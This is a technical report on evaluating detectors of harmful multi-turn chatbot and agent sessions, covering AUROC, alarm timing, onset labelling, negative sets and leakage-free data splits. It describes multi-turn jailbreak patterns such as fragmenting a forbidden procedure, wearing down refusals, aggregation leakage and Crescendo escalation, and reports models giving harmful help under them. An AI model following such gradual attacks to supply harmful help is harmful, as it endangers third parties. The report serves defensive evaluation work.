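# Evaluating detectors of harmful multi-turn sessions: AUROC over sessions, turns-to-detection and the effect of session length

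## What it means to detect a harmful session

A harmful-session detector is a classifier that estimates whether a session, taken as a whole, serves a harmful purpose. In this report, a *session* is an ordered series of turns in a conversation between a person and a language model, or in the run of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools). A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it or, in an agent run, one action and its result. Many safety filters instead judge one message at a time, or one message with its reply.

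To evaluate a detector of harmful sessions, a researcher collects labelled sessions, some harmful (the positive sessions) and some for comparison (the negative sessions), runs the detector on all of them and checks its output against the labels, as with any classifier. The evaluation is more complicated for sessions because they differ in length and because an alarm may come too late to prevent the harm.

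### Harm that no single turn contains

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a riverside path, asks a chatbot which part of town it shows, and then asks about running routes in that district. In the third turn, the user pastes in some public posts by a former colleague and asks what time of day she usually runs. In the fourth, the user asks which stretch of the route is emptiest at that hour. A new resident might ask for running routes, and a runner who dislikes crowds might ask about empty stretches, but together the answers tell the user where and when to find a particular woman alone.

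Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this pattern aggregation leakage. They list it beside related patterns, such as splitting a forbidden procedure into permitted questions, or reframing a refused request until the model complies. They define the whole class by three conditions: the session as a whole violates a policy; every turn, scored alone, stays below the threshold of a single-turn filter; and some score that takes the history into account crosses a threshold for the session. Membership therefore depends on the filter. A stricter single-turn filter would catch some of these sessions, but it would also stop more people who only want somewhere to run.

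*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) measures how much extra turns change a model's behaviour. Three small models received the same harmful goals both as a single request stating the full objective and as a conversation in which another language model played the user and followed a plan, typically of about four steps. On 132 malicious scenarios, the harm score rose from 9.85% with single requests to 86.36% with conversations for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B. For GPT-5-mini it rose from 0% to 14.39%, so a test using only single requests would have found no harm from that model. The study included only goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, so the results apply to goals of that kind and not to harmful requests in general. The experiment measures how much harmful help the models gave, not what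 a filter would have missed.

Whether a session is harmful depends as much on the model's replies as on the user's questions. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that the same series of questions can stay safe if the model answers in generalities and turn harmful if one reply supplies the missing details. They place the critical moment at the first turn where delivering the reply would give a capable person enough to carry out the harmful goal. A detector that reads only the user's messages cannot tell the safe version from the harmful one, because those messages are identical in both.

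### From turn scores to an alarm

During a session, the detector has access only to a *prefix*, the turns from the first to the current one, t. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. After each turn, the detector computes a risk score sₜ, which estimates the probability that the session is harmful given the prefix. The score logged beside the fourth message therefore describes turns 1 to 4 together. The operator fixes a threshold θ, and the first alarm comes at the first turn where sₜ ≥ θ. If no score reaches θ, there is no alarm, and the alarm time is infinite by convention.

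A prefix can warrant an intermediate score. *TRACE* (2026) includes a scale for grading the conversation so far. Its third grade, "harmful direction, not yet crossing the line", applies when the drift has become apparent but a helpful answer to the latest message would still contain nothing harmful. The fourth grade applies once a real answer to that message would have to include harmful material, however the user has framed the request. An operator who raises the alarm at grade three has more time to respond but also interrupts more people who would never have gone further.

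The examples that follow use a small invented data set of three harmful and three benign sessions, with the detector's score after each turn. The *onset turn* is the turn labeled as the start of the harmful pattern.

| Session | Label | Score after each turn | Highest score | Onset turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | harmful | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| P2 | harmful | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
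| P3 | harmful | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| N1 | benign | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| N2 | benign | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | none |
| N3 | benign | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | none |

P2 could be the conversation about the runner. Its onset is turn 3, when the questions shift from a place to one woman's habits, and its score rises to 0.7 at the question about the empty stretch.

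To compare whole sessions, the evaluator needs one number for each, the *session score*. The highest turn score is a natural choice because it reaches the threshold exactly when the detector raises an alarm at some point in the session. With θ = 0.5, the detector raises alarms in P1, P2, P3 and N2, but not in N1 or N3. Other ways of combining turn scores can change the result.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

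The *true-positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of positive sessions that raise an alarm. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative sessions that raise one. At θ = 0.5 the example detector has a true-positive rate of 3/3 and a false-positive rate of 1/3. Raising θ to 0.7 removes the false alarm in N2, but the detector then misses P3, so the rates become 2/3 and 0.

Each threshold gives one such pair of rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. For the six sessions, a threshold above 0.8 raises no alarms, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 detects P1 and P2, which raises the curve to 2/3. At 0.6, the false alarm in N2 moves it 1/3 to the right. At 0.5, detecting P3 raises it to 1, and the false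 alarms in N3 and N1 then extend it along the top edge to the right-hand corner. The area under the curve consists of a strip 1/3 wide and 2/3 high and a block 2/3 wide and 1 high, so it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

That area is the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained its meaning to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Each possible pair of one positive and one negative case counts as 1 if the positive case has the higher score, 1/2 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs equals the area under the curve when straight lines join the curve's points. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outranks a randomly chosen negative one, whatever the distribution of the scores.

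The three positive and three negative sessions make nine positive-negative pairs. P1 and P2 each score higher than all three negatives, which gives six wins. P3, at 0.5, scores higher than N1 and N3 but lower than N2, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. If N2 had peaked at 0.5, it would have tied with P3, and the AUROC would have been 8.5/9. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale, and the AUROC over the 2,958 pairs was almost the same, at 0.893. A detector whose scores carry no information has an average AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1.

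AUROC computed over sessions can be called *session AUROC*. When an attacker has split a task into steps that are each innocent on their own, the only sensible option is to judge the whole run, so *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) computes AUROC over runs. One of its comparisons has ten harmful and ten benign runs in each test. These form 100 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in ten of them. A single harmful run that scores below every benign one therefore puts ten pairs in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC by 0.10.

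### Ranking, false alarms and timing

AUROC measures how often a detector ranks a harmful session above a harmless one. Someone who wants to use the detector also needs to know whether it raises alarms at a tolerable rate and whether it raises them in time. A detector can do well on one of these three measures and poorly on the others.

A detector can rank sessions correctly without detecting harm. In the CoSafe dialogues that Mishra and colleagues examined, every harmful session has three user turns and every comparison session has one, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0.

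The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine how often a detector raises an alarm at a given threshold. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 8/9, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would never raise an alarm. A less extreme and probably more typical example comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested their detector on 14,038 conversations against a simpler version that averages the turns' representations instead of using attention to relate the turns to one another. The AUROCs were close, at 98.66% for the full detector and 96.02% for the simpler one. At the threshold both used, however, the full detector caught 92.06% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 2.82%, while the simpler one caught 75.56% with a false-positive rate of 4.62%. The AUROC averages over the entire curve, including long stretches where the false-positive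 rate is too high for practical use. Even 2.82% may be too high, since it would produce about 28,000 false alarms per million benign conversations.

Reducing each session to its highest score discards timing. If the detector had scored P1 as 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 instead of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, the AUROC would not change, nor would the true- and false-positive rates at any threshold. But the alarm at θ = 0.5 would come at turn 1, before the onset, when the user had done nothing wrong. With the actual scores in the table, the alarm for P1 comes at its onset turn. The true-positive rate at this threshold is 3/3, even though the alarms for P2 and P3 come only at the last turn, one and two turns after onset respectively.

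The usefulness of a last-turn alarm depends on where the detector sits. Shen and colleagues place theirs between the model and the user, so it can read each reply and withhold it before delivery. In the conversation about the runner, an alarm at turn 4 would then block the answer about the empty stretch. A detector that reads the log afterwards could only report that the user had already received it. Shen and colleagues count a block at the critical turn as timely, an earlier block as premature, and a later block or none as a safety breach. On benign sessions, any block is a false positive.

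Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, show that a detector can rank sessions well and flag most of the harmful ones, yet flag them at the wrong time. They tested monitors, which were language models prompted to give suspicion scores, on agent runs in which a user had split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. For each harmful run they marked a harm window, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal, and gave credit only if the monitor's first flag fell inside it. One monitor reread the whole conversation at every message and judged the combined intent of the tasks. It had an AUROC of 0.960 and flagged 95.6% of the harmful runs with false positives held to at most 10%. But its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6% of harmful runs, even at the most favourable threshold within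 that limit. Another monitor, which first extracted suspicious quotations and then scored them, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.953 but put its first flag inside the window in 49.5% of harmful runs.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues found that the whole-conversation monitor often flagged the user message immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message before the window opened. After correcting for this, the monitor was comparable to a version that judged only the agent's own actions, which had scored 43.3%. Most operators would hardly consider it a failure to stop an agent one message before it commits to harm. The 16.6% figure therefore depends partly on where the researchers set the start of the window, as does any timing score based on a labelled onset.

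## Deciding which sessions are harmful, when harm begins and what to compare them with

A session AUROC compares two groups of sessions, and the evaluator decides what goes into each. Two evaluators can report very different AUROCs for the same detector if only one counts failed attacks as harmful, or if one compares the attacks with chats about cooking and the other with real user traffic.

### Attempted or successful harm

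The label "harmful" can describe what the user was trying to do or what the assistant provided. Hu and colleagues point out that some jailbreak datasets count every attempt as positive, while others count only sessions in which the assistant produced disallowed content. They keep each source's definition in their experiments, so the positive class may mix the two.

In the six example sessions, the AUROC can change substantially depending on whether failed attempts count as harmful. Suppose the model had refused every request in P1 and the detector's scores had stayed the same. If attempts count, P1 remains positive and the AUROC is still 8/9. If only successes count, P1 becomes a negative. Its peak score of 0.8 is higher than those of both remaining positives, so the AUROC falls to 5/8. If the model had instead refused every request in P3, counting only successes would raise the AUROC to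 1, because P3 was the lowest-scoring positive.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured the gap between intent and outcome on single prompts. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals, worded each as a jailbreak, and scored them with a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns. The classifier separated the harmful prompts from the benign ones with an AUROC of 0.803. Llama complied with 27 of the harmful prompts. With those 27 as positives and the 73 failures as negatives, the AUROC was 0.220, so a failed attack usually scored higher than a successful one. A threshold that stopped about 6% of benign prompts stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but 14.8% of the successful ones.

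Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. An operator who reviews accounts for harmful aims would care about the 0.803, and one who wants to block harmful output would care about the 0.220. An outcome label also applies to only one model. The same 100 prompts succeeded 27 times on Llama, 70 times on Mistral and 10 times on Qwen, so an evaluator who changes the model has to label the sessions again.

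The share of attacks that succeed can also change which detector looks better, even when every negative is benign. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five detectors of prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in a document or web page for a model to read. For one Qwen model, they compared 800 successful and 1,200 failed injections with the same 1,000 benign prompts. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.949 on the successful injections and 0.691 on the failed ones, while PIShield had 0.637 and 0.898, respectively. Over all 2,000 injections, the two detectors were nearly equal, at 0.794 and 0.793.

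The near-tie arises because AUROC is an average over pairs. When the positives come in several kinds, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the positives. For Attention Tracker that is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794. If 80% of the injections had succeeded, with the separate AUROCs unchanged, the overall figures would have been about 0.90 for Attention Tracker and 0.69 for PIShield. The same weighting applies when the negatives come in several kinds.

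### Who judges, and where the session ends

Language models supply many of these labels, and different models can label the same session differently. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled 27 attacks successful. A second judge, Qwen3-14B with a written rubric, labelled only 14 successful, all among those 27. The AUROC for success was 0.220 with either judge, so the difference did not change the conclusion here. On Mistral's replies, however, the two judges' labels matched only 66% of the time.

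Human checks can fail to confirm many unsafe labels. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built MTAG-Bench, a dataset of 4,167 conversations. For some of the conversations labelled unsafe, they had extra evidence because the model behaved much more safely when they replaced a particular passage with neutral text and replayed the conversation. Two human annotators both confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84.2% of those conversations. Where no such replacement had worked and the label rested on language-model judges, both confirmed it in only 41.9%.

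Wrong labels limit the AUROC that even a perfect detector can reach. If a fifth of the sessions labeled harmful are actually harmless and score like the negatives, a detector that makes no mistakes gets an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the judge can score higher, which is a good reason not to label the test set with a model closely related to the detector.

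A judge also needs a rule for turning verdicts on replies into a verdict on the session. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several rules in current use, including counting a session as harmful if any reply is harmful and counting it only if the last reply is. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), between 3.9% and 37.5% of the sessions that a judge counted as jailbreaks at some turn did not count as jailbreaks at their final turn. The percentage varied with the attack method, judge and benchmark.

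Where the evaluator cuts the session also affects the detector's results. If the session runs for five turns after its first harmful reply instead of stopping there, the detector has five more chances to raise an alarm, and a late alarm on any of those turns still counts towards the true-positive rate.

### Marking the onset turn

The right definition of onset depends on what the detector reads and when it has to decide. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), a method for halting harmful conversations, uses two definitions. If the detector can check a reply before the user sees it, onset is the turn with the first harmful reply. If it must decide before the model replies, onset is the turn with the first malicious user message.

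In the conversation about the runner, the labelled onset is turn 3. A definition based on what the user has obtained would put it at turn 4, where the reply about the empty stretch supplies the last of the information. The alarm at turn 4 is one turn late by the first definition and on time by the second. A judge that reads each reply separately might find no onset, because no reply in that conversation is harmful on its own. Yan and colleagues label replies this way, without the conversation history. This method works better for jailbreaks that end in an openly harmful answer than for harm that builds up over individually harmless replies.

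An evaluator who writes the sessions can choose the turn where harm begins. The benchmark of Hu and colleagues includes 729 otherwise benign sessions with a single adversarial turn inserted at a random late position, so the onset is known exactly without labelling. But few real sessions change so abruptly, and a detector that catches sudden changes may do worse on gradual drift.

People can mark the turns instead. In the test portion of MTAG-Bench, two annotators independently marked the user text that pointed towards the unsafe outcome in each of 182 unsafe conversations. They did not see what the researchers' own model had highlighted. An evaluator could define the onset as the earliest turn that both annotators marked. However, the annotators read the complete conversation first, and a reader who knows how a conversation ends may see harmful intent in an innocent opening.

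Subramanian and colleagues also located evidence by experiment. They replaced one turn or passage at a time, kept the other user messages fixed and let the model answer again. They counted the replaced text as strong evidence if the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it fell by 0.25 to 0.40. In 86 of the 182 unsafe test conversations, no single replacement lowered the score enough, so there was no passage to mark. This would be expected if the harm was spread over several turns.

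Judging growing prefixes of the conversation takes less work. Quick (2026), in *Turnstile*, gave Llama Guard the first turn of each successful attack, then the first two turns, then the first three, and so on, and took the first prefix it classified as unsafe as the point of breach. All the conversations had five turns. Among the 79 successful attacks, the breach came at the first turn in 11, the second in 26, the third in 17, the fourth in 11 and the fifth in 4. The other ten have no listed turn. This method avoids hindsight because the judge never sees past the current turn, but it defines the onset as the turn at which the judge would raise an alarm. Llama Guard would therefore appear to have perfect timing if an evaluator tested it on the same prefixes against these labels.

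The strictness of the rule for judging when harm begins can shift timing results by several turns. Yan and colleagues place the onset at the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers call harmful, and the detector SafeDream then raises its alarm 1.11 turns before the onset on average. If one classifier is enough, the onset moves earlier and the same alarms come 1.53 turns late. If all three must agree, they come 1.54 turns early. The conversations average only about five turns, so a difference of three is very large, and a timing figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used. SafeDream still warns earliest of the five detectors under all three rules, and the order of the others doesn't change.

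### TurnGate and the earliest harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues built a detector, TurnGate, and a dataset that labels the onset of harm in every harmful session. They define the onset as the *earliest harm-enabling turn*. Let g be the harmful goal and xₜ the information available at turn t, which consists of the earlier turns, the current user message and the reply the model is about to give. A function Suff(xₜ, g) equals 1 if this information would be enough for a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise. The onset t\* is the first turn at which Suff equals 1, and is infinite if there is no such turn.

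The dataset, MTID (Multi-Turn Intent Dataset), covers chemistry and cybersecurity and starts from 200 harmful and 200 benign requests in each field. For each harmful request, an automated attacker questioned a commercial model turn by turn until a language-model judge, which checked every reply, first judged the goal to be within reach. For the benign requests, which use similar technical vocabulary for harmless purposes, the same program asked questions until it had a full answer. Running 20 sessions per request gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign sessions.

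Shen and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, confirm that the information was sufficient at t\*, and checked that it was insufficient one turn earlier. They describe the labels as empirical estimates because the true turn depends on the choice of judge and on what the attacker already knows; someone with a chemistry degree, for example, might need one reply fewer.

Every harmful session in MTID ends at the turn where harm begins, so a detector can block it at that turn, block it too early or never block it, but cannot block it late. The procedure also does not make harmful and benign sessions equally long, because a harmful session ends when the judge finds enough harmful information and a benign session ends when the question has been fully answered.

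Shen and colleagues made TurnGate by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the turn labels and then improving it with reinforcement learning that rewarded well-timed blocks. In the results below for the test sessions, the first column gives the share of benign sessions that the detector never blocked, and the other columns divide up the harmful sessions.

| Detector | Benign sessions passed | Blocked at onset | Blocked early | Never blocked |
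|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on session labels only | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reading only user messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading messages and replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

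The version that uses only session labels catches the largest share of harmful sessions in the table, 91% against TurnGate's 82%. It does so by blocking early and often, and interrupts 39% of benign sessions. Reinforcement learning reduced TurnGate's misses by about 20 percentage points, but only 7 of those points came from blocks at the right turn. The other 13 came from early blocks. Shen and colleagues don't give an AUROC for these detectors. TurnGate outputs only "pass" or "block", so each row of the table gives only one point on a ROC curve.

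Performance fell when the training and test fields differed. TurnGate trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity sessions, whereas a version trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. On chemistry, the version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of harmful sessions and let 73.9% of benign ones through, compared with 11.8% and 97.4% for the version trained on chemistry. In live tests against the same automated attacker, 26% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had one round of attempts, and just under 68% when it had five. MTID is a demanding test of timing, but it covers only two technical fields and one simulated attacker.

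### Kinds of negative session

The benign sessions in MTID are hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that resemble harmful ones. A *benign twin* is a hard negative written to match one particular harmful session in topic, form and length. In one part of MTAG-Bench, each harmful conversation has a twin from the same scenario with the same number of user turns. If a detector ranks harmful sessions above their twins, it cannot be relying on topic or turn count. In CoSafe, turn count alone would separate the classes. But few real users hold conversations like these twins, so an AUROC against them does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise in ordinary traffic.

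Filtering benign twins can also make them too easy to tell from attacks. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benign conversation on the topic of each attack, with a similar number of turns, and regenerated any conversation in which one of their three labelling classifiers flagged a turn. This keeps harmful content out of the negatives, but it also removes harmless conversations that look alarming, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms in use.

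Synthetic chats about everyday subjects are cheap to generate and almost certainly harmless. But they differ from attacks in nearly every respect, including vocabulary, tone and often authorship, so a detector can separate the two using differences unrelated to risk. Real traffic is a better guide to deployment because it includes odd requests, role-play, frustrated users and people asking about security for good reasons. However, nobody knows for certain what each user intended, and some sessions labelled benign will be attacks.

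Failed attacks are useful as negatives only for testing whether a detector can predict which attacks will succeed. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a score that detected harmful intent reasonably well had an AUROC far below 0.5 on this test. Direct attacks, in which the user states the harmful request openly, can be used as negatives to test whether a detector recognises a gradual approach. An operator would want an alarm for both direct and gradual attacks, so a detector that correctly scored both highly could have an AUROC near 0.5. Neither comparison measures the false-positive rate for innocent users.

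Large benchmarks usually mix several kinds of safe conversation, which can hide a detector's weakness on one kind. Of the 8,182 safe conversations in the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, 2,937 are synthetic dialogues from UltraChat and 2,800 are real conversations between users and ChatGPT, taken from WildChat. Only 382 are benign discussions of security or other sensitive subjects. By the weighting rule, a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 against those 382 and 0.99 against the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.97. Readers could not tell from that figure that the detector barely distinguishes these benign discussions from attacks. Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of safe conversation avoids this problem.

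### The same attacks against synthetic chats and real traffic

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector on one set of attacks against two sets of negatives. The detector extends GradSafe, which scores single prompts. GradSafe appends the word "Sure" to a prompt, as if the model were about to comply, and computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that reply would change the model's parameters. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient from a set of unsafe prompts. For conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored windows of consecutive user turns, one ending at each turn and all leaving out the model's replies, and used the highest score as the session score.

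Sheta and colleagues used 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people as positives, with two sets of negatives. One set was 183 synthetic chats by Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking and travel. The other was 2,000 WildChat sessions, sampled to match the attacks in number of turns. With windows of three turns and Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic chats and 0.76 against WildChat. At the threshold that gave the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the synthetic test, the detector flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats and 90.9% of the WildChat sessions.

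Realism may not explain the whole drop, because the synthetic chats were also shorter. Most had only two turns, while 1,260 of the WildChat sessions had more than three. Because the session score is the highest window score, a ten-turn session has ten chances to produce a high score and a two-turn chat has two. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic chats' shorter length and lower realism both make the detector look better. When they scored the whole history at once, which gives one score per session, the AUROC still fell from 0.98 to 0.74. The extra chances therefore can't be the only cause, although the length of the text may also affect that score. A set of synthetic chats with the same lengths as the WildChat sessions would separate the effects of length and realism.

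Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct. A manual check of the WildChat sample found jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests, which Sheta and colleagues kept because they are part of real traffic. Keeping them is reasonable for estimating an operator's workload, but it lowers the AUROC by counting correct flags as false alarms.

They repeated the WildChat test with other window sizes, with attacks from an automated method called Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns, and with a second underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROCs were:

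| Text scored at a time | Human-written attacks, Llama | Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user turn | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 user turns | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 user turns | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 user turns | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Whole history | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, single turns worked best for the human-written attacks. Even in conversations with seven or more user turns, the AUROC was 0.86 for single turns and 0.74 for the whole history. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless turns dilute the signal from the harmful ones. The single-turn version still caught only about half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. On Qwen, the whole history worked best, so the dilution explanation does not apply there, and no setting was much better than chance.

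The Crescendo column covers 149 attacks that a judge confirmed as successful. With windows of two turns or more, these attacks ranked below ordinary traffic more often than above it. Length may also play a part, because Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat sample to the human-written attacks, and half of the Crescendo attacks had three user turns or fewer.

Another 51 Crescendo runs had crashed, each leaving only the harmful objective, stated openly in a single request. Adding them to the positives raised the single-turn AUROC from 0.502 to 0.586. By the weighting rule, the AUROC for those 51 requests alone must have been about 0.83. The detector could recognise plainly worded harmful requests, so including these runs overstated its ability to detect gradual attacks.

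## Splitting the data so that training and test sessions are independent

An evaluator who trains a detector must hold out some labelled sessions for testing. If the test sessions share too much with the training sessions, the detector can score well by recognising material it saw in training. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) call this kind of error leakage. They use the term when the way data was collected, sampled or prepared creates a link between inputs and labels that will not exist in use. They found published results with leakage in 17 scientific fields.

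### Turns and prefixes of one session

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 sessions of eight turns each and gives every turn the label of its session. A random 80/20 split of the turns puts 6,400 in the training set and 1,600 in the test set. For any test turn, the chance that the other seven turns from its session are also in the test set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Almost every test turn therefore has turns from the same session in the training set, 5.6 on average, and they all have the label that the detector has to predict.

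In the conversation about the runner, the detector might learn from turns 3 and 4 to associate the district's name with the label "harmful". If turn 2, which asks for running routes in that district, is in the test set, the detector will flag it. This would look like early detection, although a new resident could have asked the same question.

Prefixes make the problem worse because each one contains all the shorter prefixes of the same session. If the evaluator cuts the 1,000 sessions into 8,000 prefixes and splits those at random, about 84% of the test prefixes appear word for word inside a longer training prefix with the same label.

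The remedy is to split the sessions first and cut them into turns or prefixes afterwards. With 800 sessions for training and 200 for testing, there are still 6,400 training turns and 1,600 test turns, but no test turn comes from the same session as a training turn. The test set contains 200 independent cases, so a margin of error based on 1,600 would be too narrow.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured the same effect with smartphone data. They trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and lying down, from 10,299 short motion recordings of 30 people. When they split the recordings at random, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. When they kept all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, the error rate was 27% with two people and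 7–9% with thirty. In a simulation where they could measure the true error on new people, splitting by person gave a much closer estimate of it.

The gap shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder for the classifier to tell apart. Larger numbers may reduce the gap less for conversations, since a rare name or an unusual topic can identify one session among thousands.

### Related sessions

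Two different sessions can also be too closely related for one to be in the training set and the other in the test set. Whether they are depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. By Kapoor and Narayanan's rule, dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. A company that sees the same few attack scripts every day can reasonably test on scripts that were in the training set, provided it claims only to detect new sessions that use those scripts.

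| What the evaluator keeps on one side | What a good result then supports |
|---|---|
| All turns and prefixes of a session | The detector works on new sessions much like the training sessions |
| A harmful session and its benign twin | It works on new scenarios |
| All attempts at one objective | It works on new harmful goals |
| All sessions built from one template | It works on new wording |
| All sessions from one attack family | It works on methods of attack absent from training |
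| All sessions from one source corpus | It works on data that other people collected in another way |

*Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, describes GroupKFold, which divides the data into folds, keeps each group inside one fold, and tests on each fold after training on the others. StratifiedGroupKFold also tries to keep the share of positives similar across folds. The evaluator still has to define the groups. If one session shares a template with a second, and the second shares an objective with a third, all three belong in the same group.

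Splitting twins between the training and test sets can lower a score as well as raise it. If the runner conversation is in the test set and its harmless twin, about the same path and district, is in the training set, a detector that has memorised subjects will classify the harmful version as benign. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this in MTAG-Bench by keeping twins, related scenarios and identical sequences of user messages in the same set. They put 70% of the conversations in the training set, 15% in a development set and 15% in the test set. On 364 test conversations, half of them harmful, their detector had an AUROC of 0.940.

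Some datasets contain repeated attempts at the same request. MTID, for example, has 20 sessions for every request, so a random split by session would put nearly every test request in the training set as well. Measuring how well a detector works on new requests therefore requires splitting the data by request.

Templates shared between training and test data can make a test trivial. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier of single prompts was 100.0% accurate on a random split in which 70.1% of the held-out prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the training set left out three types of attack that made up most of the test attacks.

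To reduce overlap in multi-turn data, Hu and colleagues removed any benchmark conversation that matched a training conversation as a whole, in its first or last user message, or in two or more consecutive turns at the beginning or end. These rules catch copied text but would miss conversations built from the same template if the opening and closing messages contain a different name each time.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares two ways of splitting attack families to test detectors on agent runs. In the first, every family appears in both the training and test data, so the result measures how well a detector fits the collection. In the second, each of seven families is held out in turn, along with the benign runs from the same host computers. The held-out family is also excluded from the worked examples in the prompts of language-model detectors,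 a precaution that is easy to overlook because writing a prompt doesn't feel like training.

Even a detector tested on new attack families may rely on features specific to one dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using single prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. It fell by 8 to 16.5 points for three other models.

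Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising the dataset. This was easy, since another classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But accuracy also fell on datasets containing both classes, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was half malicious.

Fomin computed the AUROC of 0.912 by pooling the scores from all the held-out datasets, because an AUROC can't be computed within a dataset that has only one class. But each dataset's scores came from a different classifier, and scikit-learn advises against measuring generalisation from predictions pooled in this way. One classifier may give generally higher scores than another, which changes the pooled ranking even if each ranks its own prompts equally well.

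### CRA-Bench

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to test detectors of gradual harm without the difference in turn count that spoils CoSafe. It has 1,200 sessions of eight user turns each, 600 harmful and 600 benign counterparts on matching topics. They are split equally among three families: fragmentation (a forbidden procedure requested in pieces), conditioning (refusals worn down turn by turn) and aggregation leakage, as in the conversation about the runner. A script generates the sessions from templates and records the onset turn. In a fragmentation session, the user begins with ordinary questions, then asks for the fragments one at a time and finally requests a synthesis. The onset is the turn in which the user asks for the first fragment.

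Mishra and colleagues split the data by session, with 720 sessions for training, 240 for validation and 240 for testing, and kept the proportion of harmful sessions the same in each set. Splitting by session ensures that no session has turns in more than one set. However, they do not describe keeping twins in the same set, and a random split with these proportions would put the twins of about 60% of the test sessions in the training set.

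Splitting by template would hardly have been possible, because sessions within a family use the same few templates. The 1,200 sessions contain 9,600 user messages but only 1,197 distinct messages, and the most common appears 200 times.

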